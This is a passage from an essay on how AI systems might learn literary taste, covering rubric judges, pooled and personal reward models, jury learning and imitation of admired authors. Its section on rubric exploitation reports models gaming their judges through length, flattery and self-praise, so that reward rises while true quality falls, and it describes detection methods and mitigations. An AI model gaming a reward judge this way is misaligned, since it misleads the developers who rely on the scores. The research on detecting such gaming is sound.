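RLMR's checklist is consistent with Sibley's view, because breaking a rule counts against a draft but keeping every rule does not make it good. Most fiction rubrics go further, but they don't try to define grace or delicacy through plain features. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the judge assesses whether dialogue is natural and whether an ending feels earned, which are already matters of taste in Sibley's sense. It need not apply necessary and sufficient conditions to do this. It learned words like "natural" and "earned" from a huge number of examples, and Sibley thought that people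 also learn such words from examples rather than rules.

Sibley's argument therefore doesn't refute this kind of rubric, but it does show how much the rubric depends on the judge. A criterion such as "the dialogue is natural" is useful only if the judge can recognise natural dialogue. Sibley imagined a man without taste who works out rules from careful observation and often says the right thing. Because the man has only guessed that an object is delicate, a slight change in it could make his rules give the wrong answer. An LLM judge that relied on similar guesses might still judge ordinary stories well.

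Even with a perceptive judge, we would still need to know how separate qualities combine to make a work good. Sibley treated this as a different problem, though he said he would also deny that "good" depends on criteria such as balance or profundity. A weighted sum assumes that each extra point for a quality always improves the work by the same amount. But the restraint that suits the harbour story might make the comedy about the wedding dull. Writing a new rubric for each commission can help, but somebody has to anticipate what the story will need.

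### How models exploit rubrics

Training a writing model is a hard test of the judge, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly scores as good. *Rubric Curriculum RL* trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a fixed rubric. The model's reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Its stories repeated phrases more often, and some contained stray symbols. One sentence broke off into punctuation marks where it should have said how long a reporter had been covering small-town oddities.

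The researchers also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on the chosen criterion for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

A judge scoring against written criteria can give an answer marks it has not earned. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases include favouring long answers, flattery and answers that include claims about their own quality. A model can raise its score by exploiting these biases while the true quality of its answers stays the same or falls.

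To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family regrade the answers every 20 training steps, then counts the items that the training judge marked as satisfied but the stronger judge rejected.

A better judge does not help if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a strong judge. A panel of three leading models compared its answers with those of the original model. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. A model can satisfy every item in a rubric while becoming less precise or more long-winded. This problem may well be worse in fiction than in medicine, where experts can write down much of what they want from an answer.

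### Attempts to prevent it

The simplest remedy is to ban specific tricks, though this works only for tricks that somebody has noticed. Moonshot's rules, for example, forbid answers that open with praise for the user or explain why they are good answers.

*Rubric Dropout* instead removes some of the criteria at random at every step, so the model rarely trains on the same list twice. *Rubric Curriculum RL* tried a version of this on fiction, and the win rate against the original model rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training begins, and could be combined with either approach.

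*Rubric Curriculum RL* changes the criteria it rewards during training. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training starts with how well the story follows the prompt and adds a new criterion every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. Originality is added last, so in the final stage it counts as much as the other twelve combined. These weights are chosen to keep the model learning and don't measure how much originality matters to readers.

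The paper also works out when a model can improve by judging its own stories. If the judge picks the better of two drafts, the expected gain in quality is the average difference between the drafts multiplied by how far the judge's accuracy exceeds chance. For example, if drafts differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.04. The gain disappears if the drafts become equally good or the judge cannot tell them apart. It becomes negative if the model starts producing flaws that lead the judge to select the worse draft more often than the better one.

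After 1,300 steps, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons on FictionBench, the paper's short-fiction test, while a model trained with a fixed rubric did so in 57.5%. Three human annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's work 70.5% of the time.

Most of the improvement on FictionBench seems to come from comparing stories instead of scoring them separately. Pairwise comparison with a fixed rubric reached 69.6%, while the changing rubric with separate scores reached 55.7%. Adding the criteria in a random order worked at least as well as moving from basic craft to style. Choosing the better story and adding up marks can lead to different results, even with the same judge. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the outside judges, preferred the new model's stories 59.2% of the time but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original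 model's, 40.0 against 40.8.

The expected gain calculation assumes that every story has a true quality, and the experiments use a GPT-5.2 score in its place. In an appendix, the researchers acknowledge that "some irreducible uncertainty remains" because reasonable judges can disagree and the true order of creative works is not always well defined. They had GPT-5.2 repeat each comparison seven times, but this only averages out the model's random variation. Their three human annotators were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs.

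## Third view: each readership has its own standard to be learned

When three annotators disagree about which of two stories is better, developers usually keep the majority's choice and discard the other. The third view, often called perspectivism, treats the discarded choice as information about the reader who made it. For example, if a union organiser is outvoted when she chooses a story about a wedding, a system that records her vote as an error learns nothing from it about her taste.

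Perspectivists want a system to learn whose standard it is applying, whether that of one person or of a wider readership, such as horror fans, professional editors or readers in one country. The method that fits this view is a personal reward model, whose scores depend on who is judging. Perspectivists object that a single score favours some readers over others without anyone having decided that it should. They can hold this view without thinking that all standards are equally good.

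### What pooling does to divided readers

A pooled reward model doesn't always favor the majority's preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's data, such as who is choosing. They prove that when hidden context divides raters, the Bradley–Terry model ranks texts by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of voters who prefer it to each alternative.

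Suppose a magazine's readers compare the harbour story (A), the wedding story (B) and a ghost story (C). Of these readers, 60% rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The pairwise results are:

| Comparison | Prefer the first (%) | Prefer the second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 100 | 0 |

A's Borda count is the average of 60% and 60%, or 60%. B's is the average of 40% and 100%, or 70%, and C's is 20%. If the data contain every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0 for A, 0.3 for B and −1.2 for C. B comes first, although 60% of readers prefer A to B.

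This happens because the model has only one number for each story. No three numbers can reproduce all the results in the table, so the fit matches each story's average win rate instead. B's score gives it a 58% chance against A and an 82% chance against C, which average to the correct 70%. But both predictions are wrong, and A actually beats B more often than not.

If the magazine removes the ghost story, only the 60–40 result remains, and A leads by log 1.5, or about 0.4. The ghost story is nobody's favourite, but its presence decides which of the other two wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and voting theory, lists this as a known fault of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.

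An editor with space for one story might well print B, since every reader ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. The editor would be choosing this compromise deliberately, but a developer who fits a pooled model gets it without choosing it, and which story the model ranks first can depend on what else was in the data.

Borda count also doesn't measure how much readers care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can work out people's average benefit from their choices alone.

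Pooling ranks texts by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every text. Supporters of the first view expect roughly this. The condition fails when readers disagree mainly about particular texts, as they might about a story of a labour dispute.

Readers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, A's supporters could claim to prefer the ghost story to the wedding story, which would lower B's count. If just over a third of them did this, A would win.

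The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of texts is compared equally often, and each text's score can take any value. Real reward models compute scores from the words, and developers mostly compare texts written to the same prompt. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that a language model can keep producing new candidates, whereas an election has a fixed list. A real reward model may therefore depart from Borda count, but it still has to give each text a single score for all readers, even when they disagree.

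Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each text. In one version, each text has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that the text divides people. The researchers tried this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained on either kind alone, the replies themselves explained 89% or 77% of the variation in estimated value. On the combined data this fell to 53%, so the model detected the division without being told about it.

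However, it could not identify which raters were on which side. The researchers also scored each reply near the bottom of its range to avoid dangerous replies. Doing the same with fiction would penalise any story that some readers love and others hate, which a perspectivist would not want.

### Personal reward models

The obvious alternative is a separate reward model for each reader, but few people will judge enough stories to train one. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reduce the amount of data needed by assuming that everyone's taste is a different mixture of the same few ingredients. Reader u's score for text x is

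r_u(x) = w_u1 R_1(x) + w_u2 R_2(x) + … + w_uK R_K(x)

All readers share the basis rewards, R_1 to R_K. Each reader u has their own weights w_u, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. This model resembles the weighted rubric of the second view, except that nobody writes the criteria. Training finds the basis rewards and the weights together from many readers' choices.

For example, suppose one basis reward gives the harbour story 2 and the wedding story 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. If the editor's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the harbour story scores 1.6 and the wedding story 0.2. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in scores into an 80% chance that the editor picks the harbour story. If the organiser's weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the scores are 0.2 and 0.9, and the chance that she picks the harbour story is 33%. When a new reader arrives, the developer keeps the basis rewards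 fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far fewer choices than training a whole model.

A reader's weights may still mostly reflect what everybody likes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two by writing each weight as a shared part plus a personal one:

r_u(x) = Σ_k (w̄_k + δ_uk) R_k(x)

Here w̄ is the same for all readers, and δ_u is how far reader u departs from it. The weights can be negative, so one reader can dislike what another enjoys. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a pooled model, and the drop in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributed.

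The method worked well on artificial users with built-in tastes, where a single shared score predicted 52% of held-out choices and each user's own score predicted 91%. The personal part gave no reliable benefit on PRISM and Community Alignment, two real datasets of people's preferences between chatbot replies. Removing it on Community Alignment changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Looking only at users with at least 200 choices made no difference.

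Eldagla and colleagues also found that LoRe's high published accuracy came from a bug. The released code stored each rejected reply as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected reply by its punctuation. When both replies were in the same format, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model that LoRe was meant to improve on.

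These results don't rule out personal taste. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, their method detected it, but they accept that the method could miss tastes that are weaker or take another form. People may also disagree less about chatbot replies like those in PRISM than about stories.

Sun and colleagues predict which of two options a new person will choose without fitting any weights for that person. They give a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, the new pair and a few of the person's past choices. They prove that a simplified transformer will remain wrong about some new people even with unlimited examples, because a choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly.

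Their remedy is to record how long people take, since they tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. If we code the two possible choices as +1 and −1, their model of decision-making implies that

score gap = average choice / (2 × average response time)

where the averages are over people with the same tastes judging the same pair. In an experiment on food choices with 42 participants, the transformer saw 16 past choices from people unlike those it had trained on. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. This may be harder with fiction, where a reader can be slow because the sentences are long.

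### Choosing a jury

Some decisions need one verdict for many readers, such as which story a magazine should print. For these, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, have the developer say whose opinions should count. They built their system to detect toxic comments online, using 107,620 comments that five people each had rated from 0 to 4. It works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment, from the text, the rater's past scores and the groups the rater belongs to.
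2. The developer fills a jury, usually of twelve, by stating how many seats go to which kinds of people.
3. The system draws many juries that fit this description from the pool of raters, and predicts every juror's score.
4. It averages the scores within each jury and returns the median of those averages.

The system also reports how often juries of the same composition would have disagreed and can search for the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict.

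A magazine could use the same method for stories. Suppose the model predicts that each editor would pick the harbour story with probability 0.9 and each union organiser with probability 0.2. On a jury of eight editors and four organisers, the harbour story would get about 67% of the votes. With four editors and eight organisers, it would get about 43% and lose.

Gordon and colleagues found that information about individual raters improved predictions of their ratings more than information about their groups did. A pooled model's predictions were off by an average of 0.90 points. The error fell to 0.81 for a model given only each rater's groups, such as gender, race and politics, and to 0.61 for the full model, which also used information about the individual. Group membership accounts for less than a third of the improvement. If literary taste is similar, "women over fifty" would describe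 a readership poorly, and shared reading habits might describe it better.

### LiteraryTaste: sixty readers and their choices

In *LiteraryTaste*, the most direct test of personal taste in literature, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 people in English-speaking countries through a freelancing site and paid them $100 each. Each person answered a survey about their reading, then chose the better text in each of 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair, so there were 2,000 pairs in all.

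The texts were passages of about 150 words from out-of-copyright novels, modern fiction, poems, Reddit stories and stories by professional writers. In 600 of the pairs, a language model had written one of the two texts. Agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.38 between groups of raters.

The researchers fine-tuned a small language model separately for each person, training it on 90 of that person's choices and testing it on the other 10. They rotated the test pairs until every choice had been tested. These personal models were right 75.8% of the time. A collective model of the same kind, trained to predict the majority vote on each pair, was right 67.7% of the time. Personal models trained on only 15 choices were still right about 70% of the time.

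The eight-point gap is weaker evidence for personal taste than it looks, because the way the researchers chose their models inflates it. They trained each model for ten rounds, tested it after every round and reported the best result. A personal model had only ten test pairs, so luck could matter a great deal. The best of ten models guessing independently would average about 74% on ten pairs, but only about 55% on the roughly 200 pairs used to test the collective model. Successive versions of one model make similar predictions, so the true inflation must be smaller, but it still favours the personal models.

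Methods that did not pick the best round predicted individuals' choices less accurately. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, reached about 62% accuracy when fitted to each person's choices. Language models given five of the person's choices reached only 55% to 56%. OpenAI's o4-mini predicted the majority vote about as well as the trained collective model did, without being given any examples.

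The 75.8% and the 67.7% also measure different things, since one is for predicting individuals' choices and the other for predicting majority votes. A fairer test would have a personal model and a collective model predict the same person's choices. The collective model might do worse on this than on majority votes, which would strengthen the perspectivist's case.

Chung and colleagues did find recognisable differences between readers. They used a language model to rate the passages on 13 features, such as suspense, grief and dialogue, and then worked out from each person's choices which features that person favoured. Most people's preferences were mild, but one person liked dialogue far more than anyone else did.

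Some tastes were widely shared. The majority votes favoured suspense, vivid sensory detail and themes of identity, and went against repetition and fragmented sentences. In pairs with one human-written and one machine-written text, only six of the 60 people chose the human-written one more often. Taste in this dataset seems to have a common part and a personal part, as in Eldagla and colleagues' formula.

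### Stated and revealed taste

Asking readers what they like would be much easier than collecting their choices. LiteraryTaste surveyed readers on how much they read and why, which genres they enjoyed, and how important they found twelve qualities, including plot, original style and rich characters. Their survey answers are stated preferences, and their choices between passages are revealed preferences.

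The survey answers helped a little in predicting a person's choices. Given only those answers and demographic details, o4-mini predicted 61.4% of the choices correctly. It did equally well with a profile that another language model had written from 90 of the person's choices, and giving it both did not help. Part of this accuracy may have come from preferences that people generally share.

The best survey-based method started with one set of weights for everybody and adjusted them slightly using each person's survey answers. It correctly predicted 62.4% of new choices by people in the training data and 63.4% of choices by people outside it, although the researchers used test results to decide when to stop training. This mostly shared standard predicted choices about as well as logistic regression fitted to each person separately.

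Some stated tastes did match people's behaviour. In one group of nine people with similar choices, all had said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers, and the passages they chose tended to be suspenseful. But two people can sincerely value "original style" and mean different things by it. Chung and colleagues recommend that developers collect choices where possible and use surveys only when they have few resources.

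### Rushes: what players want to happen next

In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) observed people playing for fun. They used GPT-4o to write six branching stories, added pictures, video and narration, and released them as games to volunteers from Microsoft's Xbox testing programme. At each branch, the player chose what happened next, usually from four options. The dataset contains 44,226 decisions by 8,167 players.

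The choices had a clear pattern. Their average entropy, a measure of how evenly people spread across the options, was 1.04, against 1.39 if players had been equally likely to pick any of four. That is about as much variety as an even split between 2.8 options. To see how much of the pattern was personal, the researchers trained several methods on the first 80% of each player's decisions and tested them on the rest:

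| Method | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.4 |
| GPT-5 without the player's history | 30.9 |
| GPT-5 with the player's history | 34.2 |
| Most popular option among earlier players | 36.4 |
| Matrix factorisation | 37.7 |

Matrix factorisation, a method from recommendation systems, represents players and options by short lists of numbers and makes similar predictions for players who have made similar choices. On this dataset, it did 1.3 percentage points better than always predicting the most popular option. That improvement is the dataset's main evidence of individual taste. LoRe applies the same idea to texts that nobody has rated yet.

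The advantage is small and came only from people who had played one game, for whom the method scored 38.4% against 35.2% for popularity. For people who had played two or more, popularity did slightly better, at 37.8% against 36.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that keen players may deliberately choose something unlike their earlier choices.

Taste also did not transfer well between stories. Matrix factorisation was right 38.9% of the time when its data included the player's earlier decisions in the same game, but only 29.1% of the time when all the player's history came from other games. A player who likes fighting in a science-fiction story may prefer to ask questions in a mystery.

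Xu and colleagues conclude that leading language models default to what most people like. Their comparison of GPT-5 with a popularity method is somewhat unfair to GPT-5, since that method uses earlier players' choices and GPT-5 has to work from the text. Choosing a character's next action is also different from judging how well a story is written. Still, GPT-5 improved by 3.3 points when given a player's history, so the history contained useful information.

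### Writing for a particular reader

Besides predicting a reader's choices, the system has to write something the reader wants. Training a separate writing model for every reader would take a lot of computing power. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained 16 versions of a small story-writing model, each to do well on a different measure of quality. They estimated a reader's weights for these measures from pairwise choices, then averaged the 16 models' parameters using the same weights.

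The method starts with equal weights and tracks which other weights remain plausible, so it can avoid drawing a confident but wrong conclusion from a few choices. After 100 choices, the personalised story models beat an equal mixture in 64.3% of comparisons that had a clear winner. The readers in this test were language models playing seven characters, and real people may be less consistent.

*StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) started from reviews by 780 people on Goodreads, a book review site. A language model turned the reviews into profiles of what each person liked in plot, characters, language, setting and theme. The researchers trained a reward model on rankings of how well rewritten chapters fit a profile, then used it to train a rewriting model. The reviewers themselves never chose between the rewrites.

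In a pilot study with ten readers, changing only the style of a passage barely raised satisfaction, from 3.43 to 3.51. Rewrites that also added detail to scenes, emotions and relationships scored 4.27. If this holds more widely, a system that adjusts only style will miss much of what readers want.

A reader's taste can also be written as a rubric. In Ueda and Takayanagi's *PREFINE* (2025), a language model plays the reader, writes three to five criteria from that reader's history, and uses them to criticise a draft over several rounds. The history can be very short, such as four film reviews or one past choice between two plots.

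On the plots, an automatic judge preferred the full method 67% of the time over simply putting the reader's history in the prompt. On the film data, the full method scored 7.49 out of 10, against 7.25 for stories written with no information about the reader. But a version without the personal rubric also scored 7.49, so the improvement did not always come from the rubric.

### Objections and replies

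Many of these systems have too little data about each reader. A pooled model such as LitBench's can learn from tens of thousands of pairs, but few people will judge even a hundred. Shared basis rewards are meant to solve this, but Eldagla and colleagues found that adapting to a new user from five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and that adapting from 50 still did no better than the shared score. Shen and colleagues sensibly start with the shared standard and depart from it only as evidence about the reader builds up. Most new readers would then get the pooled score for a while, so the third view conflicts less with the first.

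Another objection is that taste changes, and often ought to. Hume's reader prefers Ovid at twenty and later moves to Horace and Tacitus. A system that learned his taste at twenty and gave him only more Ovid might have delayed that move. Sun and colleagues note that people's preferences shift with experience, and their method can at least use recent choices without retraining. But following a change in taste is different from helping to cause one, as a good teacher might by assigning a book the student would not have picked.

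A perspectivist could answer that readers may choose a standard they do not yet hold. The student who liked the harbour story because it reminded her of home might ask for stories that experienced editors admire. A jury of simulated editors could supply that standard, as long as she can still switch back to her own.

Personal reward models could also make flattery worse. A system rewarded for pleasing one reader gets no reward for good writing that makes that reader uncomfortable. Someone who always picks stories that confirm their politics would get more of them. Xu and colleagues warn that methods for predicting engagement can be used to make products addictive, and their licence forbids malicious use.

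Developers can reduce this risk by using a personal model to predict a reader's reaction without training the writer to maximise it. An editor could use the predictions to find the people most likely to enjoy a difficult story, or to print it knowing which readers it will annoy. A company that earns money from the time people spend reading has less reason to avoid training the writer to maximise their reactions.

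The hardest objection concerns who chooses the jury. Gordon and colleagues reply that every model already has a jury. In their dataset, 74% of the raters who labelled a typical comment were white, and a pooled model reflects that composition though nobody chose it. They asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had, on average, 2.9 times the share of non-white members and changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

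By the same reasoning, LitBench's jury is whoever voted on one Reddit forum. Stating a jury's composition lets people argue about it, which they can't easily do with an average. But it also gives power to whoever chooses the jurors. A publisher who wanted the harbour story to win could keep adding editors until it did, and the tool that finds the smallest change needed to reverse a verdict would make this easier. In arguing for their method, Gordon and colleagues assume that the person using it means well.

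## Fourth view: learn from admired works instead of from ratings

On the fourth view, a system can learn to write well by studying works that a tradition already admires. It doesn't need anyone to say which writing is better, as it would with a vote, a rubric or a jury. In the same way, a student who wants to write like Alice Munro can read her stories and try to write similar sentences, without anyone first defining quality or rating the stories. The system's writing is then judged by how closely it resembles the chosen works.

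Books also carry far more information than ratings do. A preference pair records one choice, whereas a model can learn from the author's choice of every word in a 100,000-word novel. It may pick up some of the qualities that Sibley thought no list of plain features could guarantee.

### Continued training on one author

The simplest method, which researchers call fine-tuning, is to continue pretraining on books from only one author or school. The model still learns to predict the next word.

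Training a model to write on request also requires a prompt for each passage, and novels don't come with them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) made prompts by cutting an author's books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and having GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained the model to turn each description back into the author's own words.

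### Rewarding a plan that makes the real chapter more likely

Fine-tuning can make a model worse when the training texts are long and there are few of them. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, collected 30 books published in or after 2024 and used 22 of them for training. The model had to write the next chapter of a book from a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the new one. After fine-tuning on the real chapters, a small model repeated itself so much that judges preferred the version without fine-tuning 85% of the time.

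Gurung and Lapata therefore left the model that writes the chapters alone and trained another to plan them. They reward a plan if it makes the author's real next chapter easier to predict. They measure this by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −log probability that a model gives each word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The improvement from a plan is

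I = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

Suppose the harbour story becomes a novel, and in the next chapter the woman finds that her father had already signed the boat over to the company. A plan in which she goes through his papers makes words like "signature" more probable. If perplexity falls from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above 2%, so this plan gets a reward of 0.9.

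Judges who worked in creative writing preferred the chapters written from the trained model's plans to those written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to those written from an untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. Each comparison had only 20 pairs, with one judgement per pair. The 64.7% would correspond to 11 wins in 17, leaving out three ties, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about one time in six. Across 60 pairs, the improvement score correlated with the judges' preferences at 0.33. In early trials the judges almost always preferred the author's real chapter to the models' chapters, so Gurung and Lapata dropped that comparison.

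The planning model could also earn some reward without saying anything about the story. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, found that it drifted towards generic advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. They changed the reward to

R = I(real next chapter) − γ × I(random chapter from another book)

where γ sets the size of the penalty. Advice that would suit any book now raises both terms and earns little. The variety of words in the plans roughly tripled, and the plans became more specific to the chapter.

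### Telling admired texts from ordinary ones

Developers can also train a classifier to tell admired texts from ordinary ones, then use its score as the reward. If the two collections are the same size, an ideal classifier's score for text x, expressed as log-odds, is

log (probability of x among admired texts / probability of x among ordinary texts)

A passage that is four times as likely to appear among the admired texts scores log 4, or about 1.4. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method. It trains a story model with a combination of rewards, including a style reward based on authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author.

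A classifier may use any difference between the two collections, even one unrelated to quality. If the admired texts are Victorian novels and the ordinary ones are blog posts, it may reward a text for mentioning carriages. This problem probably affected the reward model that did badly on StoryRMB after training only on human and machine stories.

### The experiment with fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also compared models with human writers. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen.

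The researchers gave the same material to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passage that the summary described.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers in the US and UK. They compared a human imitation with a machine one without knowing which was which. In some comparisons, they chose the better-written passage. In others, they saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to its style.

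| Readers | Question | Odds ratio before fine-tuning | Chose AI before (%) | Odds ratio after fine-tuning | Chose AI after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Style | 0.16 | 29 | 8.16 | 74 |
| MFA writers | Quality | 0.13 | 27 | 1.87 | 58 |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 51 | 16.65 | 80 |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 57 | 5.42 | 70 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look more lopsided than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the first number. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, the odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the ratio is about 8. Applying the same conversion to the published ratios gives the percentages before fine-tuning.

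Even so, fine-tuning reversed the MFA writers' preference on both questions. General readers had already leaned towards the AI passages on quality, and their preference grew after fine-tuning.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same experiment with 131 general readers, so it is not an independent replication. Its results for MFA writers are majority votes among three of them, which makes the preferences look stronger. By that count, the writers favoured human passages in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning and AI passages in 62.2% after it.

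Chakrabarty and colleagues cite outside support from a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. As they describe it, the quiz did not compare models before and after fine-tuning on an author's work, so it is stronger evidence that readers prefer AI text in general than that fine-tuning increases that preference.

Narrowing the target to one author makes it much clearer, because readers can compare an imitation with the original. The MFA writers' judgments of style therefore shifted more than their judgments of quality. Readers can recognise Marilynne Robinson's style in a passage but disagree about whether it is good. General readers still hardly agreed about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after.

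The improvement in quality may not depend on fine-tuning on a single author. A detector of AI text flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detectability and the MFA writers' preferences before fine-tuning, and for almost none of it afterwards. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped partly by removing features typical of chatbot prose, which training on any good fiction might also do. The researchers did not test this by fine-tuning a model on a mixture of authors.

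The comparison was also uneven, since each model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works while the human writers received 20 excerpts. Neither side had to invent a story, because every prompt included a summary of events from a published passage.

Close imitation can also turn into copying. Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap in wording between their models' passages and the originals, but *Probing Stylistic Appropriation* shows how a different kind of fine-tuning can lead to more copying.

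That study, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), concerns EU copyright law. After fine-tuning on questions and answers about particular works, its models behaved less like general assistants and more like systems for retrieving those works.

### Are professional writers less predictable?

If admired works are the standard, we should be able to measure how far a model's prose is from them. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) did this with 28 models and two collections of short stories, one from the *New Yorker* and one from workshops for skilled writers. Sui gave each model a story up to a certain point, then compared the author's next sentence with the model's own. The main measure was how surprising each sentence was, calculated as the average −log probability of its words.

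The authors' sentences were two to four times as surprising as the models' when each model scored its own work. But a model naturally assigns high probability to its own sentences. When Sui had a separate model score the sentences from four of the models, the ratio fell to between 1.02 and 1.16, so most of the original gap came from the scoring method.

Sui puts more weight on a measure of how much the story so far helps to predict the next sentence:

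PMI = average of [log P(word, given the story and the sentence so far) − log P(word, given only the sentence so far)]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) was lower for the authors, which suggests that they depart more from what the story has led a model to expect. The gap remained after the change of scorer, but it was smaller. For the four models on *New Yorker* stories, it fell from between 1.56 and 2.20 to between 0.42 and 0.62.

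The gap was usually wider for models trained to follow instructions than for versions that were only pretrained. This fits the fourth view, since pretraining is a form of imitation and later training may reduce variety. However, Sui used the separate scorer only on instruction-trained models, so some of the difference between versions may come from models scoring themselves.

Surprise is weakly linked to quality. Its average correlation with quality scores was 0.07 for the authors' sentences and 0.11 for the models', so it accounts for about 1% or less of the variation in rank. The scores came from the Writing Quality reward model, which had done no better than chance on StoryRMB. Sui acknowledges that expert human judgements should supplement these scores.

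A related idea is that unusual wording is a sign of creativity. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Death of the Novel(ty)* by asking 26 professional writers to read passages closely and rate selected phrases. A phrase counted as creative if it was original and made sense both by itself and in context. Phrases with rarer word sequences were more likely to qualify, but the writers judged phrases in the rarest quarter creative only about 9% of the time. Around a quarter of the creative phrases, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", were less rare than average.

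### Calibrated surprise

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, try to separate good surprises from random ones. They argue that an excellent choice is hard to predict beforehand but almost inevitable once we know everything that bears on it, such as the characters, plot and theme. Their formula is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

X is the writer's choice and Y is the full set of constraints. H(X) is the uncertainty about the choice without knowing the constraints, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. Good writing should make the difference, H(X) − H(X|Y), large.

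The corresponding score for a single choice is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more probable the constraints make it. If the woman in the harbour story has a 1% probability of burning the boat without the constraints and a 50% probability with them, that choice scores log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. A random shark attack with a probability of 1% either way scores zero, as does a tearful farewell with a probability of 50% either way.

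The idea matches a common experience of good plotting, but part of the argument is wrong. Zou and Xu claim that when the constraints leave almost no freedom, the remaining choice must be surprising from outside. But constraints can also force an obvious choice. For example, a formal letter may have to end with "Yours sincerely". In the formula, H(X|Y) and H(X) can both be zero.

Their evidence is also thin. They used one small model, Qwen1.5-7B, to compare 20 good passages with versions they had deliberately made worse. The good version scored higher every time, but this shows only that the measure can detect damage.

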